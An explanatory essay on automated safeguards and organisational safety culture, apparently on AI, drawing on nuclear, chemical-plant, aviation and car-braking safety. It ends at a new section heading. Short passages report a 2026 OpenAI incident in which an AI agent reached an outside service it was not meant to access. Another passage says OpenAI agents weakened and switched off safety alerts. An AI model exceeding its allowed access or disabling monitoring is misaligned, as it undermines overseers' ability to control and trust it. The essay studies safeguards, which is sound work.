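# Automated guardrails and organisational culture in AI safety: what each layer can and cannot do

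## What the floor-and-ceiling claim says

Organisations that run hazardous technology guard against accidents in two ways. They install devices and software that block harmful actions automatically, and they arrange work so that people notice, report and act on problems. According to a common claim about artificial intelligence (AI), automated safeguards provide a minimum level of safety, the floor, while the way a company works determines how far safety rises above the floor and whether it stays there. The ceiling is the highest level of safety that the company's way of working allows.

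In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, software detected a problem, but people had to judge the alert and end the training run. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, reached an outside chatbot service from a run that should have had no such access. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report based on the company's own account, monitoring software flagged the contact after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. A mechanism that should have halted it automatically did not work, as Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות* reported from coverage in Fortune, so engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

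### The terms

An automated control is a technical safeguard that acts without a person deciding each time. For example, the door switch on a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens, even if the cook is distracted. AI companies use filters that restrict what a model may produce, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to keep a program away from outside networks. Popular writing often calls these controls guardrails.

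An organisational practice is anything an organisation does repeatedly that affects safety, such as reporting, review, maintenance, staffing, rewards, or giving someone the authority to stop work. *Safety Culture* (1991), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report for nuclear operators and regulators, describes crews who train on mock-ups before a complex maintenance job, staff who report errors even when they had no consequences, and incentive schemes that do not reward output alone.

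Safety culture means the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organisation weighs safety against its other goals. It is easiest to recognise when it is weak. *Safety culture*, a briefing from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes weak cultures in which people at several levels know about a hazard, or about a procedure that nobody follows. They ignore the problem because things have always been that way, or because raising a concern is unlikely to lead to action.

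Specialists have never agreed on a definition of safety culture. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here" and "a set of attitudes, beliefs or norms". The disagreement matters in practice because an inspector can watch how people do things but usually has to ask what they believe. Researchers use a separate term, safety climate, for what employees say in surveys about how their organisation treats safety. A company could do well in such a survey even if an inspector would see unsafe practices there.

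Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards in series, so that no single failure causes harm. In a typical power reactor, metal cladding surrounds the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the core and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Radioactive material has to get past all of them to reach the public. People can serve as layers too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a Soviet submarine in October 1962 that could launch its nuclear torpedo only if both the captain and the political officer consented. Both did, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow. According to the paper, the crew of any other submarine in those waters would have launched.

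### The claim in three parts

The floor-and-ceiling claim usually circulates as a slogan, which makes it hard to test. Spelled out, it asserts the following:

1. Automated controls keep working when the organisation around them is careless.
2. Organisational practice decides how far safety exceeds the baseline, and whether it lasts.
3. The two layers fail separately, so that a breakdown in one does not make a breakdown in the other more likely.

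Any of these could be false. If controls decay without maintenance, or if staff switch them off, then the floor drops as the organisation declines. There is some reason to expect this. The IAEA's 1991 report treats how long a plant's safety systems are out of service as an indicator of its safety culture, which would make little sense if the condition of the equipment didn't depend on the staff. A control can also work as designed and still protect nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros, which made working locks worthless.

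The claim about organisational practice would be wrong if accident rates varied with the quality of the engineering but not with how organisations work. It would also be weakened if good practice reliably faded after a few years without accidents, whatever managers did, because practice could then raise safety but not sustain it.

Two layers give more protection when they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control fails one time in 100 when it is needed, and that staff miss one problem in 10. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together on one occasion in 1,000. If half of the control's failures instead come from neglect that also makes staff miss the problem, both layers fail together about once in 180 occasions, more than five times as often, although each layer looks no worse when measured on its own. An organisation that multiplied the two failure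 rates to estimate its risk would not notice the difference until it had an accident.

The record of aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, medicine and spaceflight bears on all three assertions, and so do the AI incidents of 2026.

### Where "safety culture" comes from

The idea behind the ceiling is older than the AI debate. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 1986. The group expanded on the idea in a 1988 statement of basic safety principles and gave it a full report in 1991 (IAEA, 1998). By then the term was widely used in writing on nuclear safety, but according to the foreword to the 1991 report, its meaning was still open to interpretation and there was no guidance on how to assess it.

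The advisory group defines safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures that safety issues, as an overriding priority, get "the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided this into a framework that managers must supply and the response of staff working within it. The framework includes clear lines of responsibility, enough experienced people to work without undue haste, reviews by people outside the chain of command, and discipline that does not tempt anyone to hide mistakes. The group wanted individuals to have a questioning attitude. Before starting a task, they should ask themselves what could go wrong and what they would do if it did.

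The 1991 report came close to the ceiling half of the floor-and-ceiling claim decades earlier. The group held that good practices are essential but not enough if people apply them mechanically, and that the highest level of safety comes only when everyone is dedicated to it. But the group did not treat people as an extra on top of sound machinery. It traced practically every problem at a nuclear plant to human error, credited people with catching many problems in time, and counted designers and builders among those on whom safety depends. On this view, an automated control is itself the product of an organisation, so careless design can lower the floor before the plant opens.

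The group also predicted that organisations would all respond, "But this is what we do already". It therefore attached a long series of questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist.

The term reached writing on AI in the 2020s. Hendrycks and colleagues listed organisational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe from AI, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and systems that escape control. They argued that accidents can happen without competitive pressure. In 1979, a procedural failure and poor maintenance let anthrax spores escape from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, which had no competitors, and at least 66 people died. Their recommendations for AI companies included a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, and at least 30 percent of research scientists working on safety.

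They also wrote a short story about a company whose chief risk officer warns that its safeguards against misuse will not hold for a more capable model. The other executives reply that the safeguards work well enough, and he reluctantly signs off. When they dismiss his warning about the next, larger model, he resigns. A more agreeable successor approves the model, and terrorists later use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets. The company has both automated safeguards and a risk officer, but no other executive supports him, and a non-disparagement agreement keeps him from telling the public why he left.

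David Manheim's preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, from about the same time, discusses the obstacles in more detail. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about the risks, which AI developers lack. People pay attention to dangers that they meet every day or that could hurt them personally, but most of the risks from AI are rare, lie in the future, or fall on somebody else. Other industries reinforce their culture with routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known and present hazards better than hypothetical ones. AI companies also took their norms from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, which prize speed. Manheim saw some promise in systematic risk analysis, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and audits, though he thought audits help most where people already care about the result.

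Hendrycks and colleagues differ from Manheim on how safety culture relates to other safeguards. They use the Swiss cheese model of defence in depth, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and the slices cover one another's holes. They list safety culture as one slice, alongside anomaly detection and information security. For Manheim, culture determines whether the other slices do anything. If culture is one slice among several, its failures may well be separate from those of the automated controls, as the floor-and-ceiling claim requires. If the other slices depend on culture, a bad culture weakens all of them at once. The missile codes example fits Manheim's view better, even though it comes from Hendrycks and colleagues.

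The term entered public argument about AI companies in 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had co-led the team responsible for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2025) quoted the remark when another safety researcher quit the company.

### Rival views

People who put culture first doubt that the floor exists without it. Manheim argues that where nobody cares about safety, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, as when fraudulent companies go through audits or carmakers cheat on emissions tests. Part of the reason, according to a comment on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is that staff learn to ignore a safety protocol whose rules seem pointless. The comment says a company should therefore separate the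 rules that matter from those that only protect somebody from blame. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and resigned in 2026, also emphasises culture, writing "We need to talk about culture" in an essay quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

The opposing view holds that engineering should come first because people are unreliable. Safety engineers apply a similar principle in the hierarchy of controls, which ranks removing a hazard above building barriers against it, and barriers above rules and human care. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an example from AI development, in which OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model while tidying code. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and nobody halted the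 training. More diligence might have prevented the error, but an automatic check on the outputs could have run overnight without supervision.

Human attention is not steady either. According to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop series, the Harvard physician David Bates worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding staff for being accident-free can lead them to stop reporting accidents. Manheim's list of obstacles also supports the engineers' case, because a company would be unwise to depend on a safety culture if one is that hard to build in AI.

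The engineering-first view also faces a difficulty in AI because the parts are less dependable than in older industries. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast deep learning systems with highly reliable components such as gas tanks. A monitor that is itself an AI model has some of the weakness it is supposed to guard against. Proposals for "safe-by-design" AI aim to avoid this by proving mathematically that a system will stay within set bounds. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) discuss such proofs for training processes, hardware and code, but found few examples of formal safety guarantees for the most advanced models.

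Their own proposal combines the two. A developer would have to show a regulator that each major risk stays below a set threshold, such as 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, a figure they offer only as an illustration. The developer could support its case with technical evidence about the model and operational evidence about the company, including its information security, emergency response capacity and safety culture.

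A further objection is that neither culture nor engineering can be enough while there is no science of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on the goals people intend. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers still have accidents despite working from well-established theory, while AI developers have no comparable theory of the systems they build. They recommend the habits of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, but call those habits "not a panacea" for AI. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a January 2023 workshop at a Northwestern University research centre, describes a more basic gap, that the field had yet to define what it means for an AI system to be safe. More than three years after that workshop, OpenAI's agents had weakened and turned off internal monitoring alerts, and the company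 said that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for their behaviour, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

This objection is stronger against some controls than others. A filter or monitor has to recognise bad behaviour, and its makers cannot say how much it misses if they do not understand the model it watches. A block on network access can work without anyone understanding what the model is trying to do, but it must have no gaps, and a capable agent may look for them more persistently than the engineers who built the block.

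## How reliable an automated control is, and what keeps it reliable

The first part of the floor-and-ceiling claim is that automated controls keep working when the organisation around them is careless. Process engineers, who design refineries and chemical plants, can check this because they calculate how often each control will fail when it is needed.

### How an automatic shutdown works

An automatic shutdown needs a sensor, a logic unit and an actuator. On a fuel tank, the sensor might be a float that rises with the petrol. The logic unit, a small computer or sometimes only a relay, checks whether the float has passed a set height. If it has, the logic unit signals the actuator, a motor that closes the valve on the supply pipe. The shutdown fails if any of these parts fails, so engineers estimate a failure probability for each part and add them up, which is accurate only while the probabilities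 are small. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses this method.

The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a shutdown system of this kind. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the accident, describes a tank whose gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off alarms as the tank filled. A separate switch, set higher than the alarms, was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically. One night in December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling, and the switch did not respond. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped, and the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people.

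A shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, and while it is idle, a stuck valve looks the same as a working one. *Testing of Safety Instrumented Functions* explains that faults can therefore stay hidden until they are revealed by a test or a real emergency, which engineers call a demand. To find faults before a demand occurs, staff carry out proof tests at regular intervals to check that the system still responds.

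The usual measure of reliability for such a device is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. A device with a PFD of 0.01 fails on one demand in 100. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, sort shutdown functions into four safety integrity levels by PFD. Level 1 covers PFDs between 0.1 and 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 function fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

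An engineer can estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by how often the control is needed. If a plant needs its shutdown system once in 10 years and the PFD is 0.01, the engineer would expect an accident about once in 1,000 years. NTNU and SINTEF (2025), two Norwegian research institutions, point out that a plant that needs its shutdown system more often must have a lower PFD to be equally safe.

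### How testing and bypassing change the number

Suppose that a device develops dangerous hidden faults at a constant average rate λ, and that staff test it at intervals of length T and repair any fault at once. Just after a test, the device works. The probability that it has failed by some later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. The probability of a hidden fault therefore climbs in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand is equally likely at any point in the interval, so the PFD is the average height of that line, which is half its final value:

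PFD = λT/2

For example, a device with two dangerous hidden faults per million hours has one about every 57 years. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0088. If managers extend the interval to four years, the PFD quadruples to about 0.035.

Staff also bypass devices, for example during a repair or a start-up, by disconnecting them so that they cannot stop the plant. A device that is tested yearly and bypassed 5 percent of the time, about 18 days a year, misses every demand on those days and 0.88 percent of the demands on other days. Its PFD is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0088, or 0.058.

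| How staff treat the device | PFD | Demands missed | Range of safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every year, no bypass | 0.0088 | 1 in 114 | 2 |
| Test every four years, no bypass | 0.035 | 1 in 29 | 1 |
| Test every year, bypass 5 percent of the time | 0.058 | 1 in 17 | 1 |

The hardware is the same in all three cases, but differences in maintenance and bypassing make the device more than six times as likely to fail on demand in the last case as in the first. Inspecting only the equipment would not reveal the difference. At the plant that bypasses its device, halving the device's fault rate would lower the PFD only from 0.058 to 0.054, because most missed demands occur while the device is disconnected.

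The formula holds only if the tests find every fault. HSE illustrates the problem with a hypothetical valve on a plant that shuts down fully once every four years. Testing the valve only at those shutdowns gives a PFD of 0.032. Staff can also move the valve partway every three months while the plant is running, which reveals a stuck valve but not one that fails to close completely. The extra tests cut the PFD to 0.015. Even if staff did the partial test every hour, the PFD would not fall below 0.014, because the faults this test cannot reveal would still go undetected until the next full shutdown.

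Even a full proof test can't realistically catch every fault, so hidden faults accumulate over the years, according to *Effects on PFDavg Due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the equipment maker Yokogawa. Suppose yearly tests on the device in the table caught 90 percent of its faults, and the rest stayed hidden until staff replaced the device after 10 years. Its average PFD over that time would be about 0.017, nearly double the figure for perfect tests.

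Tests also have to be much more frequent than demands. If a plant needs its shutdown system every year but tests it every four years, a real emergency will usually reveal a fault before a test does. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. The fuller formulas in IEC 61508, which the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out, also include repair time and, for duplicated devices, the share of faults that disable both at once.

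At Buncefield, testing disabled the switch. The COMAH Competent Authority traced the failure to a lever that staff moved to test the switch, and that a padlock then had to hold in its working position. The manufacturer had not explained this, and the installers did not fit the padlock, apparently because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it. In that position the PFD was 1, however low a calculation from λ and T would have put it. The judge who sentenced the companies attributed the failings more to slackness and complacency than to cost cutting.

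IAEA's *Maintenance, Testing, Surveillance and Inspection in Nuclear Power Plants* also says the purpose of this work is to keep equipment as reliable as its designers assumed. A PFD on a data sheet therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the plant's staff will behave.

The λT/2 formula is also mainly about hardware, which wears out or breaks. Software does not wear out, and *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* models a software safeguard as having a fixed probability of failure at each demand throughout the product's life. A yearly test cannot restore software to its original condition, because the condition has not changed. If the program mishandles some situation, it will keep doing so until somebody rewrites it. The same is true of most automated controls on AI systems.

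Even a very low PFD shows only that a device does what its designers specified, and they may have specified the wrong thing. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the assurance of safety-critical systems, consider this the main weakness in modern aviation. They write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that accidents to modern aircraft have come from wrong or incomplete safety requirements, and none from a failure to check that the system met its specification. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Testing by the airlines would not have lowered that risk, because the mistake was in the design.

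### Which safeguards engineers may count

A plant usually has several safeguards against the same accident, so engineers need a way to assess them together. After Buncefield, the regulator and industry recommended layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for British fuel storage sites. The analyst picks one accident, lists the events that could start it, and estimates how often each happens. The analyst then multiplies each frequency by the PFDs of the safeguards between that event and the accident, adds the results, and compares the total with a target.

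*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) analyses a tank that receives petrol from ships 50 times a year. Staff open the valves to the wrong tank in one delivery out of 200, so without safeguards this mistake alone could cause an overflow once every four years. The analyst may claim a PFD of 0.1 for the alarm on the tank's gauge. With this alarm and the well-kept shutdown device from the table above, an overflow from this cause should happen about once in 4,500 years. With the device that staff bypass 5 percent of the time, it should happen about once in 690 years.

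Chambers, who works for HSE and has reviewed such analyses for 20 years, typically finds three to five credible events that could start an accident. Some analysts consider only one and so underestimate how much protection the plant needs.

The multiplication is valid only if each safeguard qualifies as a layer of protection. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, 2009 guidance by specialists from industry and the regulator, requires such a layer to be effective, independent and auditable.

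To be effective, a layer must detect the danger, determine what to do about it, and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer. The layer also needs an operator who hears the alarm and knows what to do, a valve the operator can close, and enough time to close it.

Independence means that a layer shares no component with another layer or with the event that started the trouble. If the gauge sticks, an alarm that reads the same gauge does not count as protection. The same rule can exclude people, so if an operator forgot to stop the filling, the analyst may not be able to count on that operator to answer the alarm that follows.

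A layer is auditable if staff can keep checking that it works. The guidance includes questions about how its performance could degrade, what staff need to check and how often, and how managers can confirm that the checks are rigorous. These questions apply to people as well as equipment. Checking an operator's response to an alarm requires emergency exercises and up-to-date training records, much as checking a valve requires proof tests.

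Auditability is also the condition analysts tend to neglect. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014), a conference abstract on chemical safety, observes that analysts normally settle effectiveness and independence before they finish the analysis, but often give auditability no attention until somebody has to carry out an audit, "assuming that even occurs". The plant may meanwhile run for years on a probability of failure on demand (PFD) that nobody has checked.

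The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, lists further attributes that a safeguard needs to count as an independent protection layer (IPL). *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note by the consultancy Primatech, includes two that depend on the organisation. Access security means preventing unauthorised or accidental changes to the safeguard, and management of change means reviewing and approving modifications beforehand.

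These rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that automated controls guarantee a minimum level of safety even when people are careless. An analyst who follows the rules may give no credit to a shutdown device that nobody tests, however good it was when it was installed.

### The case for engineering first

Safety professionals nevertheless have good reasons to prefer devices to rules. The hierarchy of controls, which some writers now apply to AI, usually ranks safety measures in five levels, from best to worst. For a petrol tank, the first is to remove the hazard by not storing petrol at the site. The second is to substitute a less flammable fuel. Engineering controls, including automatic shutdowns, are third. Administrative controls, such as filling procedures, training and warning signs, are fourth, and protective clothing is last.

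Removing the hazard ranks highest because it leaves no control to maintain, proof-test or bypass. A design change can sometimes work nearly as well. For example, the 2009 guidance on fuel storage excludes tanks whose overflow arrangement prevents a vapour cloud from forming, although petrol spilled from such a tank could still catch fire.

Rules and training rank low because they work only if everyone follows them every time. In Chambers's example, staff choose the right tank 199 times out of 200, which is a good record for a routine job. With 50 deliveries a year, they still make a mistake every four years. More training might halve the error rate, but new staff would need the same training, and experienced staff would still sometimes make mistakes.

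An automatic shutdown also depends on people, who have to design it properly, test it once a year and reconnect it after repairs. But managers can choose when to schedule those tasks, and a second person can check them. An operator who has to notice that the wrong tank is filling may be tired, busy with something else, or new to the job. The strongest argument for putting engineering first is that people then have to be careful less often, and at calmer times.

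The credit that LOPA allows follows the same order. Under the 2009 guidance, an analyst may claim at best a PFD of 0.1 for an operator who responds to an alarm from the ordinary control system. For a shutdown function built to IEC 61511, the analyst may claim 0.01 or better if its design and operation justify it. A safety device that does not meet the standard gets no more credit than the operator's response to the alarm.

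But this advantage depends on maintenance. The device that staff bypass 5 percent of the time has a PFD of 0.058, which is not much better than the 0.1 allowed for the operator. The hierarchy ranks safeguards by how well they work when staff maintain them properly, but that maintenance depends on procedures and training, which the hierarchy places near the bottom.

### Two controls measured in use

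The PFDs so far are calculations. Aviation and road traffic have also used automated controls on a large scale, so there is a record of the accidents that followed.

Airliners in good working order used to fly into the ground fairly often because the crew did not realise how close it was. In the 1970s US regulators required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which uses a radio altimeter to measure the height above the ground directly below. If the aircraft is approaching the ground too fast, a recorded voice tells the pilots to pull up. Crashes of this kind became much rarer over the following decades.

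The original system had no information about the terrain ahead, so it could give the crew very little warning of a steep mountainside. In December 1995, an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, hit a mountain about 12 seconds after the warning began, killing 159 people. The warnings later improved because of a better design rather than more careful pilots. The newer version, now standard on airliners, compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn the crew much earlier.

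It is hard to say how much of the decline in crashes the warnings caused. US airlines fitted the first system within a few years of one another, which left few unequipped airliners for comparison, and navigation, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same period. The system is also only partly automatic, because the pilots still have to climb when it sounds the warning.

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when it detects a likely collision with the vehicle ahead and the driver does not brake. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimated its effect by comparing cars with and without it. MITRE, a non-profit company, carried out the analysis for PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. It matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of crashes in 16 states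 between 2016 and 2023. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 49 percent less often.

This comparison could overstate the benefit of automatic braking if people who buy cars with it also drive more carefully. PARTS reduced this problem by estimating each group's exposure to traffic from crashes that the braking system should not affect. It also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. More careful driving could still explain some of the difference, but probably not a halving of crashes.

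Pickup trucks with automatic braking had 43 percent fewer rear-end crashes in a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. This is similar to the figure from the PARTS study, which is reassuring because carmakers supplied the vehicle data for that study and have an interest in the result.

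A follow-up on injuries, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found that the reduction was 55 percent for crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. In the same data, systems that only warned drivers when they drifted out of their lane did not significantly reduce the number of cars that ran off the road, while systems that also steered the car back reduced it by about 5 percent. The benefit is small, but it is consistent with the hierarchy, which ranks devices that act automatically above those that wait for a person to respond.

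Neither PARTS study could establish whether the braking system was switched on at the time of a crash. This makes the result more useful for the first part of the floor-and-ceiling claim, because the 49 percent already includes any drivers who had turned the system off or neglected the car. Most drivers in the studies had no safety department or schedule of proof tests, yet the system prevented about half of the crashes it was designed to prevent. An automated control can evidently provide a floor for people who do little to maintain it.

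This is partly because the manufacturer has built much of the upkeep into the car. The electronics check themselves repeatedly and light a dashboard warning when they detect a fault, so many faults do not stay hidden for long. In the λT/2 formula, this makes T very short for the faults the self-check can detect. The manufacturer is then the organisation that matters most, since its engineers decided what the car should check.

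The oldest cars in the data were about eight years old, so the studies cannot show how well the brakes work after long neglect. PARTS found that the brakes reduced crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023, and credited better technology for the improvement. But the newer cars had also had less time to deteriorate, which could explain some of the gap.

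The minimum protection that automatic braking provides is also low by the standards of process engineers. Halving the number of accidents reduces risk by a factor of two, while even the lowest safety integrity level requires a factor of at least ten. The comparison is loose, because the crash data include collisions that no brakes could have prevented. A braking system can halve crashes even if some owners neglect it or switch it off, but there is far less room for carelessness with a shutdown valve that may fail on only one demand in 100, since four days a year on bypass would use up the whole allowance.

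## How safeguards fail together

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of a plant's safeguards. If three safeguards each fail one time in 10 and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000, so three mediocre safeguards provide fairly good protection. But if the same neglect weakens all three, they fail together more often. In that case, the third part of the floor-and-ceiling claim, that controls and organisational practice fail separately, is also false.

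### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, devised the Swiss cheese model, in which safeguards are slices with holes. The holes open, close and move as equipment wears out or staff come and go. A hazard may pass through one slice fairly often, but an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that Reason developed the Swiss cheese model over about ten years, under the direct influence of John Wreathall, who worked for an American engineering contractor. An early version, in Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), shows five planes, one behind another, instead of slices of cheese: senior decision makers, line management, the preconditions for good work (such as skilled staff and reliable equipment), the work itself, and the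 defences. Only the last plane consists of safeguards in the ordinary sense. The other four are parts of the organisation, where many of the holes start.

Reason distinguishes two kinds of human failure. An active failure, such as a train driver passing a red signal, does harm at once, while a latent failure does none until it combines with something else. The missing padlock at Buncefield was latent until the night the gauge stuck. Reason compares latent failures, which he later called latent conditions, to pathogens that lie dormant in the body. Designers, managers and maintenance staff cause most latent failures, often years before an accident. *Human error* (2000) contrasts this view with medicine's older habit of concentrating on the mistakes of nurses and surgeons.

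For evidence, Reason used an American nuclear industry body's analysis, which traced 180 significant events at power plants in 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. By his count, people were responsible for at least 92 percent of the causes, but control-room operators were responsible for only about 8 percent. The count treats design and manufacturing faults as human failures, which is reasonable but makes the first figure less striking. It also covers only events that went wrong, so it cannot show how many similar weaknesses existed at plants where nothing happened. Reason conceded that comparing latent failures to pathogens would be of little use if investigators could identify those failures only after an accident.

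### When the organisation is the common cause

A common-cause failure is one condition that disables several safeguards at once. Suppose two identical shutdown devices each fail on one demand in 100, and one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a manufacturing defect. Both devices then fail on about 0.06 percent of demands, six times the 0.01 percent expected if their failures were independent. Adding a third identical device would lower the figure only to 0.05 percent, because the shared causes would disable that one too.

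Engineers can make two safety devices less likely to fail together by buying them from different makers and installing them in different rooms. This helps much less when the organisation is poorly run, because the same technicians may neglect both devices and the same manager may postpone both repairs.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Its inputs are invented for illustration. Suppose that an organisation is in good condition 90 percent of the time, and that each of its three layers then fails one time in 10. During the other 10 percent, maintenance is late, experienced people have left and nobody follows up alarms, so each layer fails half the time. Within each condition, the layers fail independently. The chance that all three fail together is:

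0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0009 + 0.0125 = 0.0134

All three layers fail together about 1 time in 75, rather than the 1 in 1,000 expected if each failed independently 10 percent of the time. Part of the difference is because the layers' average failure rate is 14 percent instead of 10. But three independent layers that each failed 14 percent of the time would fail together only 1 time in 364. The remaining difference, a factor of about five, is because the layers get worse at the same time.

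There are several ways to improve on 1 in 75:

| Change | Chance that all layers fail together | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0134 | 1 in 75 |
| Halve the time the organisation spends in poor condition | 0.0072 | 1 in 139 |
| Add a fourth layer of the same kind | 0.0063 | 1 in 158 |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 1 time in 10 whatever the organisation's condition | 0.0013 | 1 in 746 |

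Adding a layer that is independent of the organisation reduces the risk more than adding another ordinary layer. A fourth layer of the ordinary kind roughly halves the risk, because it works only half the time during the periods when the other layers are most likely to fail. The independent layer cuts the risk by a factor of ten, and managers would have to add four ordinary layers to do better. Even an independent layer that failed 47 percent of the time would help as much as one more ordinary layer.

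The advantage of an independent layer over an ordinary one depends on how badly neglect affects the safeguards. If each layer failed 20 percent of the time in poor conditions, instead of 50 percent, the independent layer would outperform the ordinary one by a factor of about 1.5 rather than 4.7. The inputs would also be hard to measure at a real plant. About 93 percent of the joint failures in the model happen during the 10 percent of the time when conditions are poor, so an inspector who visited on a random day would probably see the plant in good condition and miss most of the risk.

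Few safeguards are completely independent of the organisation. A relief valve that opens under pressure needs no operator, but somebody still has to maintain it. An auditor the company pays and can dismiss is less independent than a government inspector. The distance between a factory and the nearest houses is closer to being fully independent, because a change in the maintenance budget does not affect it.

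### Breaches that nobody notices

Safeguards can fail together without a common cause if faults accumulate. Jens Rasmussen, a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described the problem in the late 1980s. A plant with several layers of protection keeps running when one of them is out of action, so the person who disabled it gets no sign of having done anything wrong. Rasmussen calls this "the fallacy of the defence in depth philosophy". In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he contrasts it with driving through Paris in the rush hour, which people survive because they see the effects of their mistakes at once and can correct them.

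Suppose each of three layers has a 10 percent chance per year of developing a hidden fault, independently of the others. After one year, the chance that all three have faults is 0.1 percent. Without inspection, it rises to about 7 percent after five years and 28 percent after ten. Yearly inspection and repair would keep it at or below 0.1 percent, for the same reason that frequent proof tests keep a shutdown valve reliable.

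Rasmussen concluded that plants should concentrate on finding errors sooner rather than on making fewer of them. He thought that organisations could not, and should not, stop people from experimenting and changing procedures, because that is how they learn. Some errors are therefore inevitable. In simple arithmetic, halving how long faults last reduces the time a layer is out of action as much as halving how often they occur.

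Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, attributes these faults to staff looking for ways to do their work with less effort and managers pressing them to do it more cheaply. The savings are visible immediately, but the reduction in safety is not. Whether a shortcut is safe may also depend on what other departments have done. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and the ship's operation had each tried to work efficiently, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

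Safeguards can share a common cause of failure even where the engineering drawings show none, because the same commercial pressure acts on every department and their shortcuts tend to accumulate at the same time. Rasmussen drew this conclusion from court reports on major accidents, so it is hard to say how often such pressure leads to disaster. Many companies cut costs for years without one.

Rasmussen doubted that campaigns for a better safety culture would be enough, because they work only while they keep countering the pressure to save effort and money. He wanted managers to see how close a plant was to its limits, for example through a display that warned them when a condition for safe operation no longer held. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Rasmussen's argument to AI systems and recommends audits, incident investigations and reporting systems to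 detect drift toward those limits.

### When another safeguard adds risk

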